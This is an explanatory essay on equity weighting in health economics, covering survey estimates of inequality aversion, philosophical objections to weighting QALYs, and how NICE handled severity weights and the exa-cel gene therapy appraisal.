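Weights were higher when researchers described the groups by wealth or occupation than when they used neutral labels. One study of people in York found that a gain to an unskilled worker counted 6.8 to 9.9 times as much as a gain to a professional. With neutral labels, the highest estimate was about 3.5, and one study estimated a weight of 1.37 for someone who would die at 60 compared with someone who would die at 80.

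The review's comparison doesn't establish that people care more about inequality between classes than about inequality as such. All its benefit trade-off studies used social labels and all its discrete-choice studies used neutral ones, so the difference in results could come from the label, the method or both. The Dutch survey kept the method fixed and found the same median with and without labels, but everyone answered the unlabelled questions first and may have repeated their answers. Together with the small income weight in the slider experiment, this result suggests, though not conclusively, that labels explain less of the difference than the review implies.

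**The type of health.** A QALY lost to early death is supposed to count the same as one lost to years of pain. In the largest study in the review, with 3,669 people, respondents gave priority to patients losing length of life, but did the opposite for patients losing quality of life. If the public thinks this way, no single ε applied to QALYs can represent its views.

Theng setting of a survey seems to affect the answers. An earlier study based on face-to-face interviews with 130 people in York produced an ε of 28.9. Robson and colleagues suggest that people may give more egalitarian answers when an interviewer is present, and that the video in their own survey, which encouraged respondents to think slowly, may have reduced extreme answers. *How robust are value judgements of inequality aversion* (Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2017) found that extreme aversion was 11 to 21 percentage points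 less common among people who answered online than in discussion groups. It was also less common when the question described a specific health programme. The median answer still implied substantial aversion.

The same people can also give contradictory answers depending on how a question is worded. McNamara and colleagues describe a meeting of NICE's Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, at which 60% favoured focusing resources on the most disadvantaged, yet 83% agreed that NICE should concentrate them where they would have the greatest impact on the whole population.

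When Shimamoto and colleagues kept only the 217 respondents who spent at least ten minutes on the questionnaire, not counting the video, the median ε fell from 9.1 to 6.2. Among the 104 who spent at least fifteen minutes, it was 4.5, which gives a weight of 2.6, the same as in the Netherlands. People who take longer may differ in other ways, but this pattern is a reason to doubt the weight of 7.

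Benefit trade-off studies discard responses that fit no value on the scale, such as switching back and forth between programmes. The English survey discarded 47% of its completed responses for this reason, and the two American ones discarded 54% and 38%. Slejko and colleagues also had to drop 39 people who called the programmes equally good all seven times, although some of them may have really thought so.

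The Dutch researchers checked whether respondents could read a graph, understood the task, took at least five minutes and answered consistently. Among those who did worst on these checks but gave usable responses, 18% chose A every time and 20% chose B every time. Among those who did best, the shares were 1% and 5%. Confusion therefore seems to explain some of the apparently extreme answers in both directions. But the people the researchers excluded were more often older, poorer and less educated. Reweighting the sample by age, sex and education can't fully correct for that, which is a problem for a survey meant to establish what the public thinks about disadvantage.

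### One ε, several weights

Even if everyone agreed that ε was 10, the weight would depend on how analysts measured lifetime health. With ε at 10, the English estimates by Skarda and colleagues give these weights for people in the most deprived fifth of areas.

| Measure of lifetime health | Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | Weight on the most deprived at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 78.33 | 84.62 | 2.2 |
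| QALYs | 66.37 | 77.63 | 4.8 |
| Years without disability | 53.36 | 69.36 | 13.8 |
| Years in good health | 51.43 | 69.96 | 21.7 |

The last two measures exaggerate the gap, but many countries have no better data. For those cases, Skarda and colleagues propose scoring each year by the average quality of life of people with or without a disability, rather than as 1 or 0. Analysts would then lower the score for disability a little more, because disability tends to be worse in deprived areas.

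This problem makes it dangerous to borrow an ε from a survey. The English respondents considered a gap between 62 and 74 years, and their median answer gave a weight of about 7. Applying the same ε of 10.95 to the figures for years in good health gives a weight of about 29, which nobody in the survey endorsed.

### Deciding without an agreed figure

The direction of public opinion is much clearer than its strength. In all four benefit trade-off surveys above, between 66% and 89% of respondents who gave usable answers would give up some total health for more equality, and no participant in the slider experiment just maximised the total. The exceptions mostly come from other kinds of question. In a postal survey included in the British review, 92% thought a poor patient and a rich one should have equal priority for treatment, even though the rich one could expect to live 15 years longer. People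 may be more willing to narrow a gap between groups than to put one patient ahead of another.

The weights in recent surveys run from just above 1 to about 7, and in some Spanish and Canadian studies the median respondent was an egalitarian with no ε. The evidence doesn't rule out 7, but a weight of 2 to 3 for the poorest fifth in a country like England looks most defensible to me because the slider experiment, the stricter Dutch survey and the slowest American respondents all support that range.

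The difference can change what a health service does. In the bowel cancer study, the two reminders tie at an ε of 8. At the English value of 10.95, the targeted reminder yields 50 more equality-adjusted QALYs per 100,000 people than the universal one. At the Dutch value of 5.36 or the slider experiment's 3.5, the universal reminder yields more.

Many other decisions are the same at any plausible value of ε. *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* reports that, with medium aversion, adjusting for inequality would change the cost-effectiveness threshold by 10% or more for only 144 of 1,336 diseases in England. Even with high aversion, the change would rarely exceed 30%. This supports the threshold approach of Pandya and colleagues, because an analyst who finds that two options tie at an ε of 0.5 or 40 doesn't need to know whether the public's value is 4 or 11.

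The approach gets harder with three or more options, because Pandya and colleagues found that the option with the lowest threshold isn't necessarily the best. Suppose option B overtakes A at an ε of 2, C overtakes A at 3, and C overtakes B at 4. B has the lower threshold against A, but anyone whose ε is 5 should choose C.

Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence for the plausible range is limited and varies between studies. The bowel cancer reminders fall in the disputed part of that range. For cases like this, McNamara and colleagues suggested that a body such as NICE should set a reference level of inequality aversion, perhaps with the help of a citizens' council, so that all analysts would at least use the same one.

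## Why do some health economists keep fairness out of the number?

Even if everyone accepted the same value of ε, some health economists and philosophers would still keep it out of the calculation. Some argue that fairness covers several concerns, which can conflict, so a single weight leaves most of them out. Others believe that what society owes a person isn't an amount of benefit, so multiplying benefits can't represent it. Still other economists want weights eventually but think nobody yet knows how to apply them safely. All of them face the same difficulty, because a decision made without a weight usually implies one anyway.

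### Implied weights

Suppose a committee approves the invented drug only out of fairness to the patients who would take it. It has then given their QALYs a weight of at least 1.6. A month later the committee rejects another drug, which would give equally ill patients 1.5 QALYs but take 2.0 from other patients. Rejecting it makes sense only if the weight is below about 1.33. No single weight fits both decisions, but probably nobody will notice the inconsistency if the committee never writes a weight down.

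In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, Williams (2001) complains that debates in medical ethics tend to end with the remark that a balance has to be struck. A public body that only lists the principles it considered could use the same list to defend almost any decision. Williams argues that citizens are entitled to know how much weight the body gave each principle. He proposes asking the public to make trade-offs, much as the surveys of inequality aversion do, and adopting the median person's answer.

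Williams also replies to people who find this approach mechanical or cold. Criminal courts use numerical sentencing rules to balance retribution against deterrence and rehabilitation, and they revise those rules as hard cases appear. Most people accept this because it protects them from a greater injustice. Others complain that numbers turn patients into "mere statistics". Williams is troubled that people care so much about one named sufferer and so little about a hundred anonymous ones with the same condition, and he proposes "statistical compassion" as the remedy.

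This is a strong argument for making trade-offs explicit. It is a weaker argument for fixing a weight in advance, because Williams accepts that the rate at which people trade one good for another depends on the starting point and the context. An implied weight can also mislead, because the committee may have approved one drug and rejected the other due to firmer evidence for the first, rather than fairness.

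### Severe illness or a poor lifetime

In a 2024 lecture, Cookson asked whether it is fairer to prioritize a new drug for late-stage skin cancer or screening for maternal depression. Anyone who cares most about severe illness would choose the drug, because patients with late-stage skin cancer have very little time left. But most people who die of skin cancer are over 70 and have had better than average health and wealth over their lives, while the babies of depressed mothers can expect worse than average health and wealth. Someone who cares most about lifetime inequality would therefore choose the screening.

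The best-known version of the lifetime view is the "fair innings" argument. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes a feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, perhaps seventy years. On this view, people who fall short have been cheated, and people who exceed it are "living on borrowed time". Williams extended the idea from length of life to quality of life, so a person who has spent decades in pain has also missed part of a fair innings.

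Severity-based valuation instead gives priority to people whose health is bad now or soon will be, regardless of how healthy they used to be. The two approaches can differ widely, as an invented comparison shows.

| | Patient aged 75 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs so far | 68 | 26 |
| Future QALYs if healthy | 9 | 42 |
| Future QALYs with the illness, untreated | 1 | 30 |
| QALYs lost to the illness | 8 | 12 |
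| Share of future QALYs lost | 89% | 29% |
| Lifetime QALYs, untreated | 69 | 56 |

The fair innings argument favours the 30-year-old, who will have 13 fewer QALYs over a lifetime than the 75-year-old. Severity favours the 75-year-old if it means the share of future health lost, but the 30-year-old if it means the number of QALYs lost. So even people who agree that severity should count have to decide which definition to use.

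Nord (2005), in *Concerns for the worse off*, finds support for giving weight to severity in theories of justice, government guidelines and public surveys. He thinks it reasonable to count past suffering too, but sees little theory or evidence on how much it should count. He mainly objects to applying the idea of a sufficient innings to quality of life. This would imply that a young person with a painful knee should be treated before an old person with the same problem, because the old person has already had enough good health. Nord says this conflicts with most people's intuitions and with official guidelines in Norway and Sweden.

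The length of a fair innings is also open to dispute because people now live longer. Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2018), in *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change*, count 125 million people aged 80 and over worldwide and reject the suggestion that their longevity may unfairly burden the young.

A supporter of weights can rightly reply that a committee has to choose between the drug and the screening whether or not it uses numbers, and that a formula can include more than one concern. But a formula that includes only one concern can work against the others. A weight for severity alone would move money from the screening to the cancer drug and so could widen lifetime inequality. Cookson, who helped develop DCEA and clearly wants agencies to use it, lists among its limitations that no single number can capture every concern about equity.

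### Claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome has a more basic reason for keeping fairness separate. In *Qalys* (1993), he argues that QALYs measure only how much good a treatment does, and that critics who call them unfair are faulting them for omitting something they can't measure. Counting QALYs tends to favour the young, for example, which may be unfair to the old. Williams's fair innings weight would add to the advantage of the young, whereas Broome's idea of fairness counts against it.

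Broome defines fairness in terms of claims. A person has a claim to something when others owe it to her in particular, and need is one of the most likely reasons for owing it. Fairness requires that people receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claims. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out the surprising consequence that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if none of them gets anything. That outcome would be terrible, but for some reason other than unfairness.

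Equity weights fit this idea badly. For example, two equally healthy patients might have equal claims to one donated kidney, and either would gain 10 QALYs from it. The surgeon could toss a coin or give the kidney to the patient who is a friend. If each patient's QALYs have the weight w, the coin toss has an expected benefit of ½ × 10w + ½ × 10w = 10w, the same as giving the kidney to the friend. Weighting outcomes therefore doesn't distinguish the fair procedure from the corrupt one. Broome notes that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow for valuing an equal distribution of risk, which he finds unreasonable on the face of it.

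Social welfare functions have a related problem. Suppose three people with equal claims have 2, 6 and 10 units of some good, and three more units become available. An Atkinson function with high inequality aversion would give all three to the person with 2. But Broome (1988), in *Good, Fairness and QALYs*, argues that the other two normally have claims to the new units too, so sharing in proportion to claims would give each person one. The fairest way to share out something new may therefore not lead to the fairest final distribution, and an agency that maximises a measure of fairness would overlook this difference.

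Disability is a hard case for equity weights. In the earlier example of the operation, one patient gains 10 QALYs and the other, who has a lasting disability, gains 7. If they have equal claims to be saved, a weight of 1.43 on the disabled patient's QALYs would make their gains count equally. But the weight is attached to the patient, so it would also apply when both need the same migraine drug and would gain equally from it. The disabled patient would then have priority over the other for no obvious reason. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses the conflict using Oregon's plan for rationing medical care and its treatment of disabilities.

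The philosopher John Harris goes further and claims that patients have a right to lifesaving treatment, which nobody may deny them because they would benefit less than others. *Understanding Harris' understanding of CEA*, a reply by health economists, credits Harris with making defenders of the QALY admit whom it disadvantages, but rejects his alternative. Wailoo, Tsuchiya and McCabe (2009) point out in *Weighting must wait* that if such a right overrides everything else, the agency stops considering opportunity cost, and other patients may die as a result.

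Broome avoids this problem because he allows enough good to outweigh unfairness. The philosopher Frances Kamm described three procedures that she considered fair for choosing between saving five people and saving one. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, rejects all three and argues that only a coin toss would be fair. He would still save the five without tossing a coin, because he thinks the good of saving more people outweighs the unfairness.

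That answer is sensible, but it raises Williams's question again. If saving five people instead of one outweighs the unfairness, does saving two, or gaining 10 QALYs instead of 7? We still have to compare fairness with benefit, even if we keep them separate. Broome's theory has the same difficulty. When claims are unequal, he proposes a lottery in which each person's chance matches the strength of her claim, and critics object that nobody could calculate the chances.

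Broome's argument is most convincing when particular people compete for something that can't be divided. Agencies mostly choose between programmes for large groups, where the question of a lottery seldom arises. But his argument explains why a better survey wouldn't satisfy every opponent of weights, because a more accurate ε would still measure only how people want health to be distributed, not what particular patients are owed or whether they had a fair chance.

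### How weights can backfire

Wailoo and colleagues want economic evaluation to include equity weights one day, but they object to the assumption that reliable weights will be easy to use once economists have them.

The simple method is to finish an ordinary analysis and then multiply by the equity weight. If a treatment adds 5 QALYs and its patients have a weight of 1.5, the analyst counts 7.5 QALYs or raises a threshold of £20,000 per QALY to £30,000. Either way, the treatment passes if it costs no more than £150,000. But a patient treated at 60 may live to 85, and a weight based on age should change over those years, so the analyst has to apply it year by year inside the model.

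Economists who weight health gains by age need to know why the public favours an age group. Some people may favour today's very old because that generation paid national insurance for a lifetime and expected care in return. If so, the preference is for that generation, and it would be wrong to apply the weight to everyone who reaches the same age later.

**Combining weights** is also difficult. Suppose surveys give children a weight of 1.5 and dying patients a weight of 2. A dying child might get 3 if analysts multiply the weights, or 2.5 if they add the extra 0.5 and 1 to a baseline of 1. The public might also think the two reasons overlap and prefer 2. Surveys about one characteristic at a time can't settle this. Wailoo and colleagues warn that guessing the formula may introduce a bias no easier to defend than leaving QALYs unweighted.

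**Double counting** arises because ordinary analyses already favour some groups implicitly. When Wailoo and colleagues wrote, professionals in the UK could expect to live about seven years longer than unskilled manual workers. An analyst valuing a lifesaving treatment would normally use the average life expectancy for everyone, which credits the manual workers with years that many of them won't live. A weight for social class would then favour them a second time.

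To avoid this, analysts have to estimate each class's real gain before applying any weight, and the result may be unwelcome. Suppose the average patient gains 20 years, but manual workers gain 17 and professionals 24. With a weight of 1.1, the manual workers' gain counts as 18.7 years, less than the 20 they were credited with under the old method. They need a weight of about 1.18 to get back to 20.

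These problems are worst when analysts add a multiplier at the end. Wailoo and colleagues wrote six years before the DCEA tutorial by Asaria and colleagues. A full DCEA estimates effects separately for each group, which reduces the risk of double counting as long as analysts use real differences between groups and don't assume there are none because data are lacking.

Wailoo and colleagues argue that equity weights must balance across everyone the budget covers, so if some QALYs count for more, others must count for less. They add that the patients who lose out often have little public profile or clinical support, and that a strong weight might be appropriate for these same patients.

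Suppose an agency gives a weight w to severely ill patients, and a share p of the QALYs lost elsewhere would have gone to patients who are just as ill. If £20,000 buys one QALY elsewhere, the correct thresholds are:

for the severely ill: £20,000 × w ÷ (1 − p + pw)

for everyone else: £20,000 ÷ (1 − p + pw)

With w at 2 and p at 0.3, the threshold for the severely ill is about £30,800, well below the £40,000 that doubling would give. The threshold for everyone else falls to about £15,400. If all the losses fell on the severely ill, their threshold would stay at £20,000 and everyone else's would fall to £10,000. An agency that raises one threshold without lowering the other will therefore approve treatments that destroy more value than they create, even by its own weights.

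A weight can even hurt the patients it favours. Coyle (2024) imagines people who have both a rare disease and a common one, with a new drug for each. Before weighting, the threshold is $50,000 per QALY.

| Drug for | QALYs gained | Extra cost | Cost per QALY | Cost per weighted QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare disease | 0.25 | $23,000 | $92,000 | $46,000 |
| The common disease | 0.30 | $14,550 | $48,500 | $48,500 |

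At first only the drug for the common disease passes. Then the agency gives treatments for rare diseases a weight of 2, and Coyle assumes that this lowers the threshold to $47,500 per weighted QALY. Now only the drug for the rare disease passes. The same patients gain less health than before, and treating them costs $8,450 more.

The agency could instead apply the weight to the patients, so that it covers all their treatments. Since the weight would then cover more of the budget, Coyle assumes that the threshold falls further, to $45,000. The drug for the common disease passes at $24,250 per weighted QALY, but the drug for the rare disease, which was the reason for the weight, now fails. Coyle chose the figures to illustrate the point, and few real cases will be so clear-cut. But agencies often make the mistake of giving priority to a disease when they care about the person who has it.

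A modest equity weight may also matter less than disagreement over how to measure QALYs. Broome describes an invented woman who is indifferent between ten years in poor health and five in full health, which gives poor health a score of 0.5. She is also indifferent between those ten years in poor health and a gamble with a 71% chance of ten healthy years and a 29% chance of death. Analysts who use gambles to set scores would record 0.71. Broome thinks 0.5 is right and that the gamble gives a higher score because she dislikes risk. Using the gamble raises the value of her years in poor health by 42%, as much as an equity weight of 1.42 would.

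The calculations weaken the claim that an explicit weight is automatically better than an implicit one, because a badly applied weight can give favoured patients less health than they would have had without it. But they don't prove that equal weights are correct. An agency that can't say who bears the opportunity cost doesn't know how an unweighted decision affects fairness either.

### Methods between the two positions

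Several methods try to take fairness into account without relying on a single multiplier. They differ in how much they leave to the committee.

**Multi-attribute equity states** are closest to weighting. Researchers would describe people in the way that questionnaires such as the EQ-5D describe health. They would first choose the characteristics that matter, such as age and severity, and divide each into levels. Four characteristics with three levels each would give 81 combinations, called "states". A person with no characteristic that calls for special treatment would have a weight of 1. Members of the public would compare whole states, so the dying child would get a weight for her particular combination of characteristics.

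An analyst would then look up the weight and apply it to losses as well as gains. This solves the problem of combining weights, but it makes the opportunity cost harder to estimate, because the analyst needs to know how many of the people who lose out are in each state.

**Multi-criteria decision analysis** keeps the QALY total as one criterion among several. A committee scores each option on every criterion, weights the scores by how important it judges each criterion to be, and adds them up. Here are some invented scores out of 100 for Cookson's two programmes.

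| Criterion | Importance | Skin cancer drug | Depression screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total health | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| Severity of illness | 30% | 90 | 20 |
| Lifetime inequality | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| **Weighted score** | | **61** | **57** |

The drug wins, but if the committee swaps the weights on severity and lifetime inequality, the screening wins by 63 to 54. The method shows the conflict and lets the committee include concerns that don't fit into a QALY, but it still needs weights and ends with one number. The scores can also hide opportunity cost. Ward, Mujica-Mota and colleagues reviewed 68 studies in *Incorporating equity concerns in cost-effectiveness analyses* and concluded that only DCEA and mathematical programming, which searches for the best mix of programmes within a budget, were suitable for assessing opportunity cost.

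**Extended cost-effectiveness analysis** also measures financial protection. Where patients pay for their own care, an illness can ruin a family financially, so a study of a free vaccine might report both the deaths it prevents and the medical bills it saves families in each income group. The analyst doesn't have to convert the bills into QALYs. Ward and colleagues note that financial protection may not matter in every health system, and it presumably matters less where care is free.

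**A dashboard** shows the total alongside the results for each group and lets the committee weigh them. Cookson's lecture illustrates the benefit with two hypothetical examples from England. One is a drug for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder more common in deprived areas. It costs £40,000 per QALY, above the £30,000 threshold he uses, but narrows the health gap between the richest and poorest areas. At an ε of 10, the equity-weighted cost is £28,125, and a threshold analysis shows the committee that the drug passes at any ε above about 8.

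The other example is a programme of lung checks for smokers and former smokers. It costs £14,286 per QALY but widens inequality, because fewer people in deprived areas attend. Equity weights raise the cost only to £16,341, so a committee that looked at the weighted figure alone would approve the programme unchanged. The breakdown by group shows that the problem is attendance. Cookson suggests offering the checks from vans in supermarket car parks, a change that could raise total health and reduce inequality but that a committee would not have found by adjusting the weights.

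Williams's complaint that a list of considerations can justify almost anything applies to dashboards. Wailoo and colleagues would also object to relying on a dashboard alone, because they want less of each decision to happen in the "black box" of the decision-maker's head. A committee can answer much of this criticism by publishing the lowest weight that would justify each decision it makes on grounds of fairness. For the invented drug, it would publish a weight of 1.6, and patients whose own treatment needed only 1.33 could then ask why the committee had turned it down.

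## What did health agencies do when they had to choose?

NICE accepts equity weights for severe illness but rejects them for social disadvantage. Since 2022 its committees have been able to count a QALY for the most severely ill patients as 1.7 ordinary QALYs. In 2023 a drug company tried to give extra weight to QALYs for people in deprived areas. NICE rejected those weights, but its committee then made an allowance for inequality.

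### Weights for the severely ill

NICE's first weight of this kind was its 2009 end-of-life rule, which let committees give up to 1.7 times the usual value to treatments that extended terminally ill patients' lives by a few weeks or months. A later review of NICE's methods found limited evidence that the public puts extra value on extending life at its end. It found stronger evidence that the public puts extra value on helping people with severe conditions in general, including conditions that mainly reduce quality of life. In January 2022, NICE replaced the rule with the severity modifier.

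NICE's severity modifier depends on how much future health patients lose under existing treatment, compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population. NICE calculates this loss both in QALYs (the absolute shortfall) and as a share of the health they would otherwise have had (the proportional shortfall). It uses whichever measure gives the higher weight.

| Share of future health lost | QALYs lost | Weight | Threshold × weight |
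|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 85% | Less than 12 | 1 | £25,000–£35,000 |
| 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 | 1.2 | £30,000–£42,000 |
| At least 95% | At least 18 | 1.7 | £42,500–£59,500 |

At the top of the range, the most a drug can cost jumps from £42,000 per QALY when patients lose 94% of their future health to £59,500 when they lose 95%.

The modifier also favours severity over lifetime health. The invented 75-year-old who loses 8 of her 9 remaining QALYs loses 89% of her future health and gets a weight of 1.2. The 30-year-old loses 12 of 42 QALYs, which seems to reach the cut-off too, but NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year before it calculates the loss. If she would otherwise live to 80, her loss shrinks to between 3 and 6 QALYs, depending on whether the illness shortens her life or makes all of it worse. Her weight is therefore 1, even though she will have much less health over her lifetime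 than the older patient.

NICE derived the figures 1.2 and 1.7 from its past decisions, not by asking the public how much severity matters. According to NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), the change had to be "opportunity cost neutral", which means that the new weights could not take more health from other patients than the end-of-life rule did. NICE therefore worked out how to spread the same amount of extra weight over more conditions. A more generous scheme would have needed the health department's approval.

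The design met that standard. Of 91 decisions up to July 2024, 24% received a weight of 1.2 and 11% received 1.7, so the average weight was about 1.125. Under the old rule, about 18% of decisions qualified, and if all of them had received 1.7, the average would have been almost the same. NICE now tracks this average and will investigate if it stays below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

Some patients lost priority so that others could gain it. NICE's staff judged that 22 of the 91 decisions would have met the old end-of-life criteria. Under the new rule, seven of these received a weight of 1.7, 14 received only 1.2, and one received no extra weight. Of the other 69 decisions, 11 gained a weight, including some for cystic fibrosis and chronic hepatitis D.

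The weights are neutral only in comparison with the rule they replaced, because NICE didn't lower the threshold for conditions that aren't severe, which it would have to do under Wailoo and colleagues' argument. The severity modifier inherited this problem from the end-of-life rule, and the government made it worse with the 2026 rise in the threshold. NICE (2025) explained that the rise was meant to help pharmaceutical companies and would probably let it recommend three to five more medicines a year. The rise multiplies the acceptable price of every new drug by 1.17 to 1.25, about as much as the lower severity weight does, but it doesn't raise the value of QALYs for patients of existing services.

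The public may want a different pattern of weights from NICE's. Hayes analysed 990 survey responses in *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* and found that the median value of a health gain rose with severity until patients were losing 65% of their future health, then levelled off. NICE's weight, by contrast, stays at 1 until the loss reaches 85% and then rises. The survey also implied a higher weight than NICE's at almost every level of severity. Hayes cautions that the results need confirmation, partly because NICE discounts future losses and the survey didn't.

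NICE has commissioned a larger study with the health department. Its main phase began in January 2026, and the final report is due at the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). The weights will stay as they are until then, which will be more than five years after NICE introduced them without good evidence of their size.

For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses another weight, which depends on how much each patient gains. The basic limit is £100,000 per QALY. The weight is 1 for gains of up to 10 QALYs per patient and rises in equal steps to 3 at 30 QALYs, where the limit becomes £300,000 per QALY. A gain of 20 QALYs therefore counts four times as much as a gain of 10, because it has twice as many QALYs, each with twice the weight. An Atkinson function would instead give each further QALY less weight as a person's health improves. NICE argues that the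 high limits reflect the difficulty of developing medicines for very small groups of patients, so this weight is partly an incentive for companies.

Norway and the Netherlands also give priority to severe illness, but each uses only one of NICE's two measures. Norway uses the number of healthy years lost, which tends to favour the young. The Netherlands uses the share of future health lost, and in 2015 its health care institute set reference values of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY for three levels of severity. Agencies also differ widely in how much priority they give to severity. The highest Dutch value is four times the lowest, compared with 1.7 times in England.

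### The gene therapy appraisal

NICE had to decide about social weights when Vertex Pharmaceuticals submitted a treatment for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. People with the severe form need a transfusion every few weeks for life. The transfusions load the body with iron, which damages the heart and liver, and the drugs that remove the iron are toxic and hard to take. A stem cell transplant can cure the disease but requires a matching donor.

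Vertex's therapy, exagamglogene autotemcel (exa-cel), uses the patient's own stem cells. A laboratory edits one gene in them so that the body starts making a form of haemoglobin normally found in fetuses, and doctors return the cells in a single infusion. In the main trial, 39 of the 42 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a transfusion.

In the UK the disease is most common in people of Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi origin. Patients from ethnic minorities find it especially hard to get a matched donor. Many also live in deprived areas, and taking time off work and paying for transport make frequent hospital visits harder for them. This made the treatment a good candidate for an equity weight.

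Vertex made a DCEA its main analysis. It divided patients into five groups by how deprived their area was and weighted each group's costs and benefits using an ε of 11, the value from the English survey. The external assessors, a University of York team that NICE uses to check companies' evidence, preferred 3.5, from the later slider experiment. With the English lifetime health figures used earlier, lowering ε from 11 to 3.5 cuts the weight on the worst-off group from about 7 to about 2.

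The assessors had a more serious objection than the value of ε. Deng, Corbett and colleagues (2023), in *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating transfusion-dependent beta-thalassaemia*, found that Vertex had calculated the distribution of opportunity costs from figures for women instead of the whole population. When they corrected this and made other changes, exa-cel landed in the worst corner of the equity impact plane, "both cost-ineffective and inequality increasing". (One of them was Susan Griffin, who had helped write the DCEA tutorial with Asaria and Cookson.)

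The published papers leave out the figures because the price is confidential, but an invented example shows how a treatment for a disadvantaged group can widen inequality. Suppose a therapy gains each patient 10 QALYs and costs £1 million more than standard care. At £20,000 per QALY, other patients lose 50 QALYs for each person treated. Suppose 35% of those treated live in the most deprived fifth of areas and 10% in the least deprived fifth. The table shares out the losses in three ways, all of which NICE now asks companies to test.

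| How the losses fall | Share of losses, most and least deprived fifths | Net change in QALYs, most deprived fifth | Net change in QALYs, least deprived fifth | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 20% and 20% | −6.5 | −9.0 | Narrows |
| Slightly more on the deprived | 22% and 18% | −7.5 | −8.0 | Narrows a little |
| Moderately more on the deprived | 24% and 16% | −8.5 | −7.0 | Widens |

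A shift of four percentage points in who bears the losses reverses the effect on inequality. If a therapy widens the gap, a higher ε lowers its value, so Vertex's choice of 11 would have weakened its case. Even in the top row, the most deprived fifth is worse off than if the NHS had never bought the therapy, and the gap narrows only because richer people lose more.

### What the committee decided

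NICE refused to let the committee use either value of ε. It concluded in its position statement, published in NICE's *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating transfusion-dependent beta-thalassaemia [ID4015]* (2024), that the surveys of inequality aversion were not robust enough to support weights. The committee could consider who would gain and by how much, but not a total that weighted some groups more than others.

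The committee also rejected a severity weight of 1.2 and a discount rate of 1.5% a year for future health, both of which would have helped exa-cel. Vertex had used the lower discount rate to claim the severity weight. At the standard 3.5%, Vertex estimated a loss of 9.51 QALYs, or 42% of future health, and the assessors estimated 3.78 QALYs, or 17%. Both estimates were far below the cut-offs. Vertex complained that the modifier discriminates against diseases that worsen over time, and the example of the invented 30-year-old suggests that the complaint had some merit. The committee replied that using both measures of loss already accounted for more than the immediate risk of death.

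Vertex also wanted the 1.5% discount rate for the main cost-effectiveness calculation. NICE permits this when a treatment is likely to restore people with a very severe condition to full or nearly full health for a very long time. The committee agreed that the disease was severe enough but was not sure that exa-cel would reverse existing organ damage or that its benefits would last, so it used 3.5%. At that rate a QALY 30 years from now counts as 0.36 today, compared with 0.64 at 1.5%, so using the lower rate would have raised the value of that QALY as much as an equity weight of 1.8.

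Still, the committee concluded that patients faced clear health inequalities and that exa-cel would probably reduce them. In response, it accepted more uncertainty in the clinical evidence, because social barriers and a lack of funding had held back research on the disease. It also accepted a higher ICER than it otherwise would have, while acknowledging that other NHS patients would be worse off as a result.

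That was not enough for routine funding, because the ICER was still too high under the committee's preferred assumptions. It fell within the acceptable range under more optimistic assumptions, so in 2024 NICE recommended exa-cel through managed access, under which the NHS provides a treatment while the company collects more data for a later review. Patients qualify if they are at least 12 and suitable for a transplant but have no matched related donor.

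The committee and the assessors reached opposite conclusions about inequality partly because they compared different people. The committee considered the disadvantages that thalassaemia patients face, such as the shortage of donors for ethnic minorities. The assessors estimated the effect on rich and poor areas across England, including people who would lose other services. Exa-cel could help a disadvantaged group and still widen the gap between areas. But the committee should have explained why it prioritised the first comparison. It acknowledged that it did not discuss the assessors' concerns about the DCEA in detail.

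NICE also considered a distributional analysis when it appraised exa-cel for sickle cell disease, another inherited blood disorder. It now cites exa-cel as an example of how it can pay a higher price where there are significant health inequalities.

### The 2025 rules

Because of the exa-cel dispute, NICE had to decide whether to adopt a weight for reducing health inequalities, a question it had postponed. In 2020 a NICE working group had concluded that there might be a moral case for one, but that designing it would be complicated. NICE consulted on new rules in January 2025, received 135 comments from 26 organisations and individuals, and published the rules in May.

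Under these rules a company may submit a DCEA as supporting evidence but not as its main analysis. NICE's *Support document* requires results for each fifth of areas ranked by deprivation, including the health gained, the health lost elsewhere and the difference between them. Companies must normally assume that every group takes up the treatment at the same rate and bears an equal share of the opportunity cost, and must also test the two less equal distributions in the table above. They may divide patients by another characteristic, such as ethnicity, if they can justify it. They may not apply weights based on social characteristics or on an inequality aversion parameter.

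The committee then decides whether the effect on inequality is substantial. If so, it may accept a higher ICER for a treatment that reduces inequality or require a lower one for a treatment that increases it. NICE refused to define "substantial" or say how far the ICER limit can move, because the causes of inequality differ so much between diseases. It expects committees to make such adjustments only in exceptional circumstances and does not allow them to recommend a treatment for some social groups but not others.

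NICE's *Health inequalities task and finish group report* (2025) gives several reasons for the ban on weights. Studies differ on how averse people are to inequality, and it isn't clear what their questions measure. Nobody has established a conceptual basis for using the answers in NICE's recommendations. A fixed set of weights would also build one set of social preferences into the analysis. NICE thinks new evidence is likely to contradict such a set, which might then be hard to change.

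The first reason is strong, given how much the survey estimates vary. But NICE applies a stricter standard to social weights than to severity weights. When it introduced the severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7, it had evidence that people care about severity but no good evidence of how much. The task group describes public opinion on health inequality in almost the same way, saying that people clearly support reducing it but that the strength of their support is substantially uncertain. NICE commissioned a study to find out how much people care about severity but decided not to commission one for social weights, so the evidence it considers missing will probably take longer to appear.

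NICE already had a weight for dying patients, so it could calibrate the new severity weights by keeping the total cost the same. It had no such starting point for deprivation. This defence of the difference explains how NICE chose the severity weights, but it doesn't make 1.7 a better estimate of public values than a deprivation weight of 2 would be.

NICE's history partly supports the worry about embedding preferences. NICE replaced its end-of-life rule, so weights can change, but this took 13 years, and NICE designed the new weights around the cost of the old ones.

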